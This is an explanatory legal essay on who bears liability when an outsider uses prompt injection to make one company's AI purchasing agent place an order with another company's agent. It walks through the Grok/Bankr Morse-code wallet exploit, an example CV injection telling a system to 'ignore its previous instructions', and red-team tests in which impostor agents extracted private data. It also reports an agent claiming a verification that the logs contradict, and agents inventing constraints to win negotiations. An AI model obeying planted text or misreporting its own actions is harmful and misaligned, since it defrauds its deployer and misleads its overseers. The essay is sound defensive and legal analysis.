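# Who bears liability when one company's AI agent instructs another company's agent

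## AI agents, agency law and the loss to be allocated

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions, such as placing orders or making payments, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents both to buy and to sell, so one company's agent often deals with another's. Sometimes an outsider manipulates one of the agents into ordering goods that its owner never wanted, then disappears with the goods. A court, an arbitrator or the companies' own lawyers must then decide which of the two companies bears the loss, though both dealt honestly.

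US law has not settled who is liable for an AI agent's acts, according to a June 2026 overview by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The firm expects courts to apply existing law: product liability, negligence, contract, statute and, prominently, agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another.

### How one company's agent buys from another's

A company that deploys a purchasing agent first decides how much freedom to give it. In November 2026 Amazon's cloud business added agents to AWS Marketplace, its store for business software. Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that a customer can give an agent a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases must be referred to a person. An agent that is building a website and needs a sign-in service could pick a vendor, start a free trial and perhaps pay for a month without waiting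 for anyone. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president in charge, told Shao that the buyer is responsible for setting these guardrails. They are internal to the buyer, so a seller learns of them only if the buyer discloses them.

The two companies' agents also need a common message format. One is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and more than 150 organizations now support, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*. Each seller's agent has an agent card, a file listing its identity, capabilities, address and login method. The buyer's agent reads the card and sends a message. The seller's agent usually opens a task, which is a numbered unit of work, and returns the result, called an artifact.

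Google's *Getting Started with Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, a tutorial written for an early version of the standard, runs through these steps with a purchasing agent that orders a pizza and a burger from two sellers' agents. The pizza agent accepts the order at once, but the burger agent first asks for confirmation, and the purchasing agent passes that request to the customer. Google's instructions also let the purchasing agent confirm on the customer's behalf if the customer confirmed the order earlier in the conversation, so a seller cannot tell from a "yes" alone whether a person has just given it.

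The seller also cannot see how the buyer's agent produced its message. A2A treats agents as what Ghumare calls "opaque", so neither side has access to the other's tools, memory, model or internal plan. Once a task has ended as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, a buyer's agent that tries to cancel it receives an error. Reversing a finished order requires a new agreement or legal action.

### How an outsider takes control

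AI agents make expensive mistakes even when no outsider interferes. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) cites a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. A hijacked agent, by contrast, is one that an outsider has made to act against the wishes of its deployer, the company that put it into use. The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that the agent reads.

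The weakness arises because a language model receives its owner's instructions and outside material as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no separate channels for orders and information. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, the candidate has given it an order without having access to the recruiter's computers.

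For years, SQL injection attacks exploited a similar confusion in databases, until programmers learned to make databases treat outside input strictly as data. David C doubts that anyone will find as complete a fix for language models. Training a model to favor its owner's instructions, or marking outside text as outside text, only makes a successful attack less likely. He therefore advises companies to assume that some attacks will succeed and to use ordinary software to restrict what the agent can do. For example, injected text can override a spending limit written into a purchasing agent's instructions, but it can't override a limit that the payment system itself enforces.

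### Principal, agent and third party

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control, and who can change the principal's legal position. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCS*, gives the example of a building manager who accepts a student's application for an apartment. The owner now has a tenant whom the owner may never have met. The owner is the principal, the manager is the agent, and the student is the third party. Companies can fill any of these roles, but Kleinberger says a computer program cannot be a legal agent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would apply agency law to software only by analogy, but the analogy still requires the legal terms.

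Actual authority is the power to act that a principal gives an agent, in words or by implication. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal tells an assistant to send a document overnight for up to $100. The assistant has authority to pay a courier $95 but not $150.

An agent has apparent authority to bind its principal when the principal has led a third party reasonably to believe the agent has that authority, even if the principal privately told the agent otherwise. The belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent."

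A subagent is someone an agent appoints to do work the agent agreed to do for the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

Ratification is a principal's later acceptance of an agent's unauthorized act. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, it binds the principal as if the agent had acted with actual authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires a conscious decision to approve the act, made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

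### Three separate questions

"Who is liable?" combines three questions that courts answer under different rules. Kleinberger similarly considers "Is X an agent of Y?" a bad question unless it specifies for what purpose. His example is Mr. Jaggers, the lawyer in *Great Expectations*, who is an unnamed benefactor's agent for delivering money to Pip but apparently not for receiving messages, since he refuses to carry Pip's thanks back.

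Agency law only partly determines whether the company is bound by the deal. Kleinberger imagines Hadley suing Baxendale over an oral contract to which only Baxendale's clerk had agreed. Agency law determines whether the clerk's words count as Baxendale's, while contract law determines whether those words formed a contract and on what terms. Hadley has to win on both issues. If a buyer is bound and the seller has performed, the buyer owes the price.

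The company may owe damages even where no contract binds it. Under the American Law Institute's text, a company that carelessly lets others believe that someone is acting for it can be liable to those who relied on that belief and suffered a loss, even if it never told them so. The company may also be liable under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Tort damages ordinarily depend on what the victim lost, not on the price in the order. Tort law also uses different categories. Kleinberger notes that "employee" is the label that matters in most tort cases, because an employer is automatically liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work.

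*Can the company recover from someone else?* When a human agent oversteps, the principal can try to recover the loss from the agent first. The assistant who spent $150 against a limit of $100 owes the principal the extra $50. An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so its deployer has to turn to the developer (the company that built the model or the agent software), other suppliers or an insurer. Frankfurt Kurnit thinks that many of the earliest significant disputes will be between businesses and AI vendors, each trying to shift responsibility to the other. Such a claim doesn't reduce what the deployer owes its counterparty, the company on the other side of the transaction. Even if the developer has promised to reimburse the deployer, the deployer still has to pay the counterparty first, and it bears the loss itself if the developer cannot pay.

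### The Northfield order

The following invented dispute, with fixed figures, shows how each rule would allocate the loss. Northfield, a manufacturer, uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent has an internal limit of $50,000 per order, which suppliers do not know about. Northfield has told its suppliers in writing that the agent may order on its account, and the largest order so far was $48,000.

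Northfield's agent reads a catalogue page in which an outsider has planted instructions. It orders $300,000 of parts from a supplier called Harbor, for delivery to an address that Northfield has never used. Harbor's sales agent accepts within seconds. Harbor ships the parts, which cost it $210,000, and the thief collects them and disappears. One fifth of the parts turn up later. Northfield has not paid.

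The first calculation is what each company loses if one of them bears the whole loss. The table counts the recovered parts at the order price if Northfield keeps them and at cost if they go back to Harbor.

| | Northfield | Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| The order binds Northfield | Pays $300,000, keeps parts worth $60,000: loses $240,000 | Receives $300,000 for parts that cost $210,000: gains $90,000 |
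| The order does not bind Northfield | Pays nothing | Takes back parts that cost $42,000: loses $168,000 |

The same parts are missing in both cases, but the two losses differ by $72,000, which is Harbor's markup on the missing four fifths. Northfield pays that markup if the order stands. If the order falls, Harbor goes without its profit on a sale that no genuine customer wanted. For the same reason, it matters whether Harbor sues for the price or for damages. A claim for the price starts at $300,000, while a negligence claim for Harbor's out-of-pocket loss starts at $168,000, before any reduction for Harbor's own carelessness.

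The evidence for apparent authority is mixed. Apparent authority rests on what the principal communicates to the third party, and Northfield's letter to suppliers mentioned no limit. But the order was more than six times the size of any before it and went to an unfamiliar address. Business practice for orders of this size is also unclear. Bill Fitzgerald, an executive at the compliance firm Vanta, told Shao that he expects agents to handle small, frequent purchases alone and people to stay involved in deals of $1 million or more, which leaves a $300,000 order somewhere in between.

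Both companies could have added safeguards. The $50,000 limit evidently existed only where injected text could override it, since a check in Northfield's ordering system would have stopped the purchase. Harbor's agent, like the pizza seller in Google's tutorial, didn't ask for confirmation. If Harbor had built it like the tutorial's burger seller, it would have asked, but the hijacked agent might well have confirmed the order. Calling a person at Northfield would have been a better test.

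### The order of the steps

A decision-maker should begin by reading any contract between the two companies, because its terms may already settle some of what follows. The remaining work goes in this order:

1. Establish what happened: what the agent read, what it sent, which controls were in place, and whether an outsider caused the order or the agent simply erred.
2. Decide whose message the order was. Lawyers call this attribution, the finding that a message or action counts as a particular person's. If the order does not count as Northfield's, Harbor's claim for the price fails unless Northfield adopted the order afterwards.
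3. Test authority. The internal limit is a serious obstacle to actual authority for a $300,000 order, so Harbor's case depends on apparent authority. If Harbor proves it, Northfield owes the price.
4. Where the order passed through agents of other companies, follow the authority from one to the next and find out who appointed each of them, and with what power to do so.
5. If authority is missing, look at what Northfield did once it knew the facts. Keeping the recovered parts could amount to ratification.
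6. Ask whether a rule on fraud losses moves some or all of the loss to the company whose carelessness let the thief in.
7. Turn to tort, both for what Harbor may claim from Northfield without a contract and for what the losing company may recover from developers and other suppliers.

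## Establish what happened, with the Grok and Bankr transfer as the example

The Grok and Bankr cryptocurrency transfer of May 4, 2026 is a good case for practicing the first step, reconstructing the exchange. Two companies' AI systems took part, an outsider manipulated one of them, and part of the exchange was public. But several of the facts a court would most want come only from one company's account.

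### The transfer of May 4, 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' posts on the social network X. Bankrbot, the agent of a separate service called Bankr, launches and transfers crypto tokens on instructions in ordinary language, including posts on X. On May 4 Bankrbot moved 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to an outsider's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* put their value at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* put it near $174,000.

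Before the attack, Grok's wallet had acquired a Bankr membership NFT, in effect a digital membership card, which widened what the wallet could transfer. BeInCrypto and John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* both report that the attacker gave the wallet the NFT. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker "identified" it there. If the attacker supplied it, an outsider expanded the powers of someone else's wallet just by sending it an NFT. This is easy to check because the blockchain publicly records such transfers.

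The attacker then posted an encoded payment instruction on X, reportedly in Morse code. Grok decoded it and posted the plain-English version in a reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and made the payment. The attacker never needed the wallet's private key, the secret code that authorizes payments. He quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and his X profile disappeared within minutes.

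### Who controlled the wallet

Grok's wallet existed by March 2025. On March 7, an X user asked Grok to name a new token, Grok suggested DRB (short for DebtReliefBot), and the user launched it through Bankr, according to Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*. Bankr generates a wallet for an X user when that user interacts with its bot, as ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* explains. Grok's wallet then began to collect a share of the trading fees on DRB and other tokens, which the news site BlockTempo put at more than $182,600. So strangers' requests to a chatbot were enough to create a wallet with money in it, without anyone at xAI having to ask for one.

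Bankr says that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet", meaning Grok's account on X, and that Bankr holds neither the funds nor the keys. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, added that the wallet had no administrator at xAI. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if control follows the X account, then whichever company runs that account had control, whether or not any employee ever used it. Bankr also offers safeguards such as a list of permitted recipients, but by its own account nobody was managing Grok's wallet who could have turned them on.

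BeInCrypto reports that Bankr "signed and broadcast" the transfer, which it could do only if it had the key or could get another system to sign. An investigator should therefore ask which systems could sign a payment from this wallet and whose instructions they accepted. Saying that someone had "control" of the wallet doesn't answer either question. Whether Bankr was entitled to rely on Grok's reply is a legal question about apparent authority.

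### What rests on Bankr's account

Bankr's 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok, to stop one language model from passing malicious instructions to another. Bankr's developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent, and have since added a stronger one.

Press reports from 2025 support the first half of this story. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reported on March 13 that Bankrbot had stopped responding to Grok after Grok's replies led to the creation of 17 tokens. BlockTempo instead attributes the cutoff to someone having already tricked Grok out of money. It reproduces a March 7 post in which 0xDeployer wrote that Grok "was swindled" out of its fees. By his account, somebody claimed the fees on Grok's behalf, which sent them to Grok's Bankr wallet, and then tricked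 Grok into sending them away.

The report of an earlier loss is thus genuine and was made at the time, though it again comes from Bankr's founder. If he was right, Bankr had known for fourteen months that outsiders could use Grok to empty the wallet. That would matter a good deal to a court judging how careless Bankr was.

Only Bankr has said that a rewrite dropped the block. Its code history could confirm this and show when it happened. The history could also show when Bankr added the switch that lets account owners stop Bankrbot from acting on replies posted on X. CryptoSlate describes the switch as already available before the attack, while BeInCrypto presents it as part of Bankr's response.

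The account of the recovery also comes from Bankr, whose 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20%, about $35,000 at BeInCrypto's valuation, with the DRB community. CryptoSlate cites reports that the attacker kept some tokens as an informal "bug bounty", a reward companies pay people for reporting security flaws. A group called the DRB Task Force disputes this and calls the episode theft. It says the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. The dispute could affect the size of any claim, because if somebody with authority over the tokens agreed to let him keep the 20%, that share may no longer be recoverable from Bankr or xAI.

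Later summaries of the case add little proof. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* draws on two press reports and qualifies nearly every step with "reportedly" or "allegedly". The text of OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* is labeled as AI-generated. Neither CryptoSlate nor BeInCrypto quotes anyone at xAI. An outsider can verify only the blockchain record without trusting either company, and that record contains the payment, its amount, and the addresses at both ends.

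### Four situations that look alike to the other side

A company that receives a bad order usually sees only a message that appears to come from a customer's agent. At least four events could have produced that message.

Grok's own software wrote the reply in response to deceptive input and posted it from Grok's real account. Nobody needed to disguise the command in that reply, because Bankrbot was built to act on commands in posts.

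A thief steals the credentials of a company's agent (the password or key that identifies it) and sends the order himself. The message passes the usual identity checks even though the agent never produced it.

An impostor doesn't use the company's credentials and relies instead on a convincing name. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports a test of this on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for one person, and some people had several agents. The testers registered three agents under official-sounding names, which required only ordinary registration. The three contacted other agents about an invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One received messages from all three within eight seconds and replied with a list of its real contacts and summaries of their private conversations.

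An agent can also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) describes an agent that exposed a chief executive's bank balances and spending to his colleagues. This happened because several agents were sharing one cloud computer.

These four cases have different legal consequences. If a thief or an impostor wrote the order, the customer's agent did not send it, and the supplier starts with a much weaker claim for the price. If the customer's agent sent the order because it was deceived or mistaken, the supplier can at least point to a message from the customer's own system.

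### The records that distinguish them

Three kinds of record do most of the work.

| Situation | Company's log of what its agent sent | Login records | Copy of what the agent read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deceived by what it read | Contains the order | Normal | Contains the attacker's text |
| Stolen credentials | No such order | Valid credentials, perhaps from an unfamiliar machine | Nothing connected with the order |
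| Impostor | No such order | No use of the company's credentials | Nothing connected with the order |
| Error without an attacker | Contains the order | Normal | Ordinary material |

A deceived agent and a mistaken one differ only in the last column. Identity checks can't tell them apart, because in both cases the right agent used the right credentials. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) makes the same point about payment fraud, where identity signals don't distinguish fraud from normal use when the credential's owner causes the loss.

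The copy of what the agent read therefore matters most, and is also the easiest to lose, because web pages change and people delete posts. CryptoSlate could not examine the attacker's message to Grok because it was no longer available. Reports suggest that the attacker combined Morse code with other formatting tricks, but without the text, nobody outside the companies can tell what Grok was responding to. Grok may have accurately translated a puzzle whose answer was a command, or it may have followed an instruction to pass a command to Bankrbot. These explanations suggest different faults in Grok. xAI or X may still have a copy of the message, and a claimant would want to request it early.

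The receiving company's records can't supply the missing information. In another Microsoft Research test, an attacker told one agent that it was the "onboarding buddy" of a second agent and should ask about the second agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire rather than forwarding the message, and over five messages the second agent disclosed its owner's medical schedule, disability accommodation and emergency contact. Nothing in the questionnaire pointed to the attacker, so an investigator relying on the victim's log would have traced the questions to the wrong person.

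Longer chains are even harder to reconstruct. The same team sent one agent a message with instructions to hand over its owner's wallet data and pass the instructions on. The message reached all six agents in the test group and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. Each agent chose the next recipient, and the victims' owners paid for more than 100 model calls. An investigator would need logs with consistent timestamps from every company along such a chain. Microsoft Research recommends that platforms keep clear records of which agents communicated what to whom, and some proposals for new liability rules would require such logging.

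Asking the agent afterwards is not a reliable way to establish what happened. One agent in the impostor test reported that it had completed a verification, but the system logs did not support this. Running the agent again on the same material may not reproduce the original result either, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. The rerun should at least use the software version and settings in force at the time, because a test of Bankr's agent from before its rewrite, or after its repair, would have found the block in place.

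Even a complete log of one agent may not explain a loss. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 weaknesses in how agents and commerce services exchange messages on three leading platforms. Attacks that exploit them work whichever model the agent runs. An investigator who finds nothing strange in what the agent read should check the platform before concluding that the agent erred.

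Missing records leave particular questions unanswerable:

- Without a copy of what the agent read, nobody can reliably distinguish deception from plain error.
- Without login records, a company that denies sending an order has only its agent's log to support the denial, and the company itself keeps that log.
- Without a history of settings and software versions, nobody can establish which safeguards were working when the loss occurred.

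### Experiments with manipulated trade

Most evidence on how often manipulation succeeds between agents with different owners comes from simulated markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft, where AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and other agents sold on behalf of restaurants or contractors. The buying agents could search, ask questions and pay, and the selling agents answered and made offers. All the customers and businesses were invented, and the larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

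The researchers gave some businesses an honest description and others one of five manipulative ones. Three used methods that also work on people: fake awards, invented reviews, and scare stories about competitors. The other two were prompt injections. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulating business. The manipulation hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically averaged less than one such payment, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulator.

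The study counted diverted payments, so we can't use it to estimate how much money a company would lose. The sellers themselves did the manipulating in the study, whereas in a dispute like Northfield's, an outsider deceives the buyer's agent and neither the buyer nor the seller knows about it.

A strange order on its own is weak evidence of an attack, because the same market produced many bad purchases without any manipulation. Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. One model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes bought far too much with no apparent criterion. More choice often made the results worse. When GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, received 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 44%.

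A follow-up, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), did look at money. It simplified the market to one buyer and one seller haggling over ten coffee beans. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, who had $30 to spend, so any price per bean between $4 and $8 left both better off. When GPT-5.1 played both sides for 1,000 rounds with no special instructions, every deal fell in that range.

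The researchers then generated about 30,000 bargaining strategies from Wikipedia articles and gave them to the buyer's agent. Many were absurd. In one, the buyer claimed that its payment software had a mathematical limit that prevented it from offering more than $3. The table gives the share of negotiations in which the seller's agent accepted less than the beans were worth to it.

| Model acting as seller | Negotiations ending in a loss |
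|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

These figures are the frequency of losses, not their size. In some negotiations, Qwen3-4B gave up nearly everything it had. For a company whose agent makes thousands of deals, one loss in 200 is a regular expense.

The transcripts would also be awkward evidence, because they show a buyer making false claims during a negotiation but contain no injected instructions. A lawyer would have to argue about whether the false claims amounted to deception and whether the buyer's deployer was responsible for them.

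All the models in both studies date from 2024 or 2025, and companies were using newer ones by late 2026, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates for current agents. Huang and colleagues mention companion work that found a similar pattern with the later GPT-5.4, so the weakness persisted in at least one later model.

### The Northfield records

In the Northfield order, the most useful record is a copy of the catalogue page as the agent read it, because the outsider could have removed the planted text from the live page within the hour. If Northfield kept only its outgoing orders, it could show that its agent had ordered $300,000 of parts, far above the $50,000 limit, but not that anyone had made it do so. Harbor could reply that the agent had simply made a bad purchase.

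Harbor's records are also incomplete. It can't see inside Northfield's agent, so it has only the messages, the result of any login check and its own agent's log. If Northfield claimed that a thief had used its credentials, Harbor couldn't disprove it from these records. It would need Northfield's logs, which US courts allow a party to demand during a lawsuit. If the exchange used A2A, the two companies could use the task numbers to match their records line by line.

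Northfield's settings history should show that the limit was only in the agent's written instructions, and Northfield would then have to explain why its ordering system had no limit. Harbor would face a similar question about the delivery address. Its log should show the new address, the addresses on earlier orders, and whether Harbor's agent compared them.

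## Decide which company the agent's message belongs to

Suppose complete records of the Northfield order show that Northfield's own agent sent it through Northfield's account after reading text planted by an outsider. Lawyers have two ways to decide whether such a message counts as Northfield's.

One way to attribute a message to a company is to treat the AI agent as a tool. If a company's computer sends an order by fax, the order is the company's because the company uses the machine, and whether the computer had authority doesn't matter. The other way borrows from agency law and treats the AI agent roughly like a purchasing clerk, whose orders bind the company if the clerk had actual or apparent authority to place them.

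For routine orders, the answer is the same whether the software is treated as an agent or a tool, but it differs when the software exceeds a limit. A clerk who orders $300,000 of parts against a $50,000 limit has no actual authority to do so, and the supplier has to prove apparent authority. A tool has no authority in the first place, so under the tool approach Northfield's $50,000 limit is just a setting that failed, and Northfield has to find a defense elsewhere, mainly in contract law's rules on mistake. Calling the software an agent therefore gives the deployer an extra defense here, even though it may sound like a way to hold companies more responsible for AI.

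### Whether software can be a legal agent

The usual starting point in the US is a comment in the American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement*, which says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent at common law and that "at present" programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes this as the apparent consensus but raises two doubts. The words "at present" suggest that better technology could change the rule. The comment also cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side, such as John Fischer's 1997 argument that the law should treat a computer like a human agent when a principal uses it like one.

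Deborah DeMott, the *Restatement*'s sole Reporter (lead drafter), returned to the question in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). She still considers an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and a legal agent of neither. Mik (2026) explains why in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of the article. Agency is a consensual relationship between two persons. The agent owes the principal loyalty, works under the principal's control and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. Software meets none of these conditions, and making it more capable doesn't change that, because legislatures decide what has legal capacity. DeMott also warns against borrowing only some agency rules, because they come with others that few people have in mind, such as the rule that a principal is taken to know what its agent knows.

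DeMott does leave some room for apparent authority. She suggests that it could provide "anchor points for liability" when a company presents a tool to others as if it were an agent. Mik has two objections:

- Apparent authority may be redundant. If the AI agent is a tool, its user is already responsible for what it does, and nobody needs a further doctrine to reach that result.
- Apparent authority depends on a third party's belief about an agent's power to act for someone else, so the third party has to perceive two entities. Mik doubts that a shopper dealing with a bot on Amazon's website distinguishes the bot from Amazon. She expects the doctrine to be even harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other.

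The redundancy objection works well for an agent doing its job, but less well for a hijacked one. A company is responsible for its tool because it is using the tool. If an outsider has taken control, the company can reply that the outsider was using it. Apparent authority avoids that argument because it depends on what Northfield led Harbor to believe, not on who controlled the software. Mik's second objection is also weaker in Northfield's case than in Amazon's, because Northfield told its suppliers in writing that its agent could order on its account, which presented the company and the agent as separate.

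Other scholars think the tool comparison no longer fits. Kolt quotes Matthew Scherer, who points out that agency law already expects agents to have intelligence and discretion, and sometimes to act against instructions, which people don't expect of a tool like a fax machine. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whose 2011 book is the fullest treatment of the subject, suggest that the case for applying agency law grows with the software's autonomy. This is a plausible compromise, but it gives a judge no way to tell how much autonomy is enough for agency law to apply.

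Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, make a more developed case for treating AI systems as "non-personal agents". They argue that an AI system needs no rights, mind or money to be an agent for this purpose, because the responsibility always falls on a person or company. They start from contract law, which has never depended on private intention. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. Gervais and Nay conclude that a machine's "yes" can be binding so long as it is attributable to a party that can bear responsibility for it.

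They then argue that a deployer should bear more risk when its agent has more autonomy. A principal who gives an agent discretion normally bears the consequences of how the agent uses it, and a deployer usually knows more than its counterparty about the system it has chosen. To show how much discretion current systems exercise, they had two AI agents negotiate a software license 100 times without templates or scripts. Every session ended in agreement. The agents wrote terms nobody had specified and invented budget ceilings and cost constraints to gain an advantage.

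The experiment is limited evidence, partly because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran it and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Also, no outsider interfered with either agent, so the results bear on agents that use a broad mandate in surprising ways. Northfield's agent had a narrow mandate and broke it because someone else planted instructions. The argument that a principal accepts the risk of the discretion it grants doesn't obviously apply to discretion it withheld.

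Simon Chesterman thinks agency law stops being useful in the hardest AI cases, where the system has escaped its user's control, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. Anthony Bellia argued in 2001 that a relationship between a person and a bot would be "unrecognizable" as one between principal and agent.

The comparison to agency law is also a poor fit because more than one company can shape what an AI agent does. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, who keep a persistent and partly hidden influence over an agent while it nominally acts for the user, and argues that agency law can't properly account for this role. If the developer's training left Northfield's agent prone to obey text on a web page, the developer's choices helped shape the order too. But Harbor believed it was selling to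 Northfield, so the developer's influence matters more to whether Northfield can recover its loss than to whose order Harbor received.

The tool approach has stronger support in US law, because both the *Restatement* and the main statute on electronic contracts adopt it. A lawyer for Harbor should still make both arguments, first that the order was Northfield's own act, and as a fallback that Northfield's letter gave its agent apparent authority.

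### What the tribunal decided in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Few decisions deal with a company that disowns its AI system. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim over an airline refund. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested applying for the reduced bereavement fare after the trip, but employees later said the airline didn't allow this. The tribunal ruled in Moffatt's favor.

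Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Low (2024) reproduces the tribunal's reply in an email to other private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for the information there.

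The tribunal thus treated the chatbot as a tool. Treating it as a human representative would probably not have protected Air Canada either, because under agency law a principal is normally responsible for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work. Mik reads the decision as support for her point that customers see the company and its bot as one entity.

Besides holding Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's words, the tribunal had to find each element of negligent misrepresentation. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* lists these as a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance, and a resulting loss. According to a commentary on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal considered it reasonable to rely on the chatbot and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. The damages were $650.88 (Thompson,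 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). If Moffatt had already known the real policy, the chatbot's statement would still have been Air Canada's, but the claim would have failed for lack of reliance.

The decision is a weak precedent for a dispute between companies. Hedley (2024), in an email, called it a "low-level decision" that analyzed the problem only superficially. The case also lacked the features that make Northfield's difficult. Nobody had tampered with the chatbot, the other party was a person, and the claim was for the consequences of wrong information, not for the price of goods. Harbor could cite the decision against an argument that "the agent did it, not us", but it gives a court no guidance on how to treat a third party who caused the agent to act.

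### The US statute on electronic contracts

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) is a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted. It applies between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, and the circumstances can show that agreement. Northfield's letter to its suppliers and its earlier orders should be enough to show it.

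The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Despite the name, the drafters describe such a program as a tool and add that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They assumed that the program could act only within its preset programming. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce software able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition with that in mind. An AI purchasing agent easily fits the definition, but the drafters left open what its greater autonomy should change.

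Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms, so Northfield can't escape the contract by showing that no employee saw the order. The drafters explain that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Northfield could argue that this intention didn't cover orders above $50,000, because its instructions to the agent included that limit. Harbor would answer that it could not see the limit and that, under contract law, what matters is what the other side could reasonably understand.

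Under Section 9, an electronic message is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which includes acts of that person's human agents and electronic tools. The drafters give three examples of how a purchase order can meet this test: the person types their name in an email, an employee with authority types the person's name, or a computer the person has programmed issues the order automatically when stock information falls within certain parameters.

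The last example resembles Northfield's case, except that the drafters' computer does what its owner programmed it to do. Harbor would say that the order was Northfield's act because Northfield's tool composed and sent it. Northfield would say that the outsider acted, using Northfield's software.

The drafters treat hacking as a matter of proof. If a company claims that a hacker intervened, the other side may need evidence of a security procedure, such as a code or a login check, to overcome that claim. The stronger the procedure, the more convincing the evidence. This approach works well if the alleged hacker stole a password, but it is little use against prompt injection, which leaves the login records looking normal.

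A court is more likely to attribute the order to Northfield than to the outsider. The outsider never had access to Northfield's account, and Northfield's software selected the supplier, wrote the order and submitted it. Northfield also decided which pages the agent could read and what it could do afterwards. But the text of section 9 doesn't settle the point, and a court that gave more weight to who caused the order could attribute it to the outsider.

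**Section 10** concerns changes and errors in transmissions between the parties. Suppose a buyer wants 100 widgets. If the buyer's system alters the order to 1,000, the drafters call this a change, and if the buyer types 1,000 by accident, they call it an error. The section has three rules:

1. The parties may have agreed on a security procedure for detecting changes and errors. If one party followed it, the other did not, and it would have revealed the problem, the party that followed it can escape the effect of the faulty message.
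2. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can sometimes undo it, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must give prompt notice, follow reasonable instructions for returning what arrived, and have received no benefit from it.
3. In all other cases, the parties' contract and ordinary law apply, including the law of mistake.

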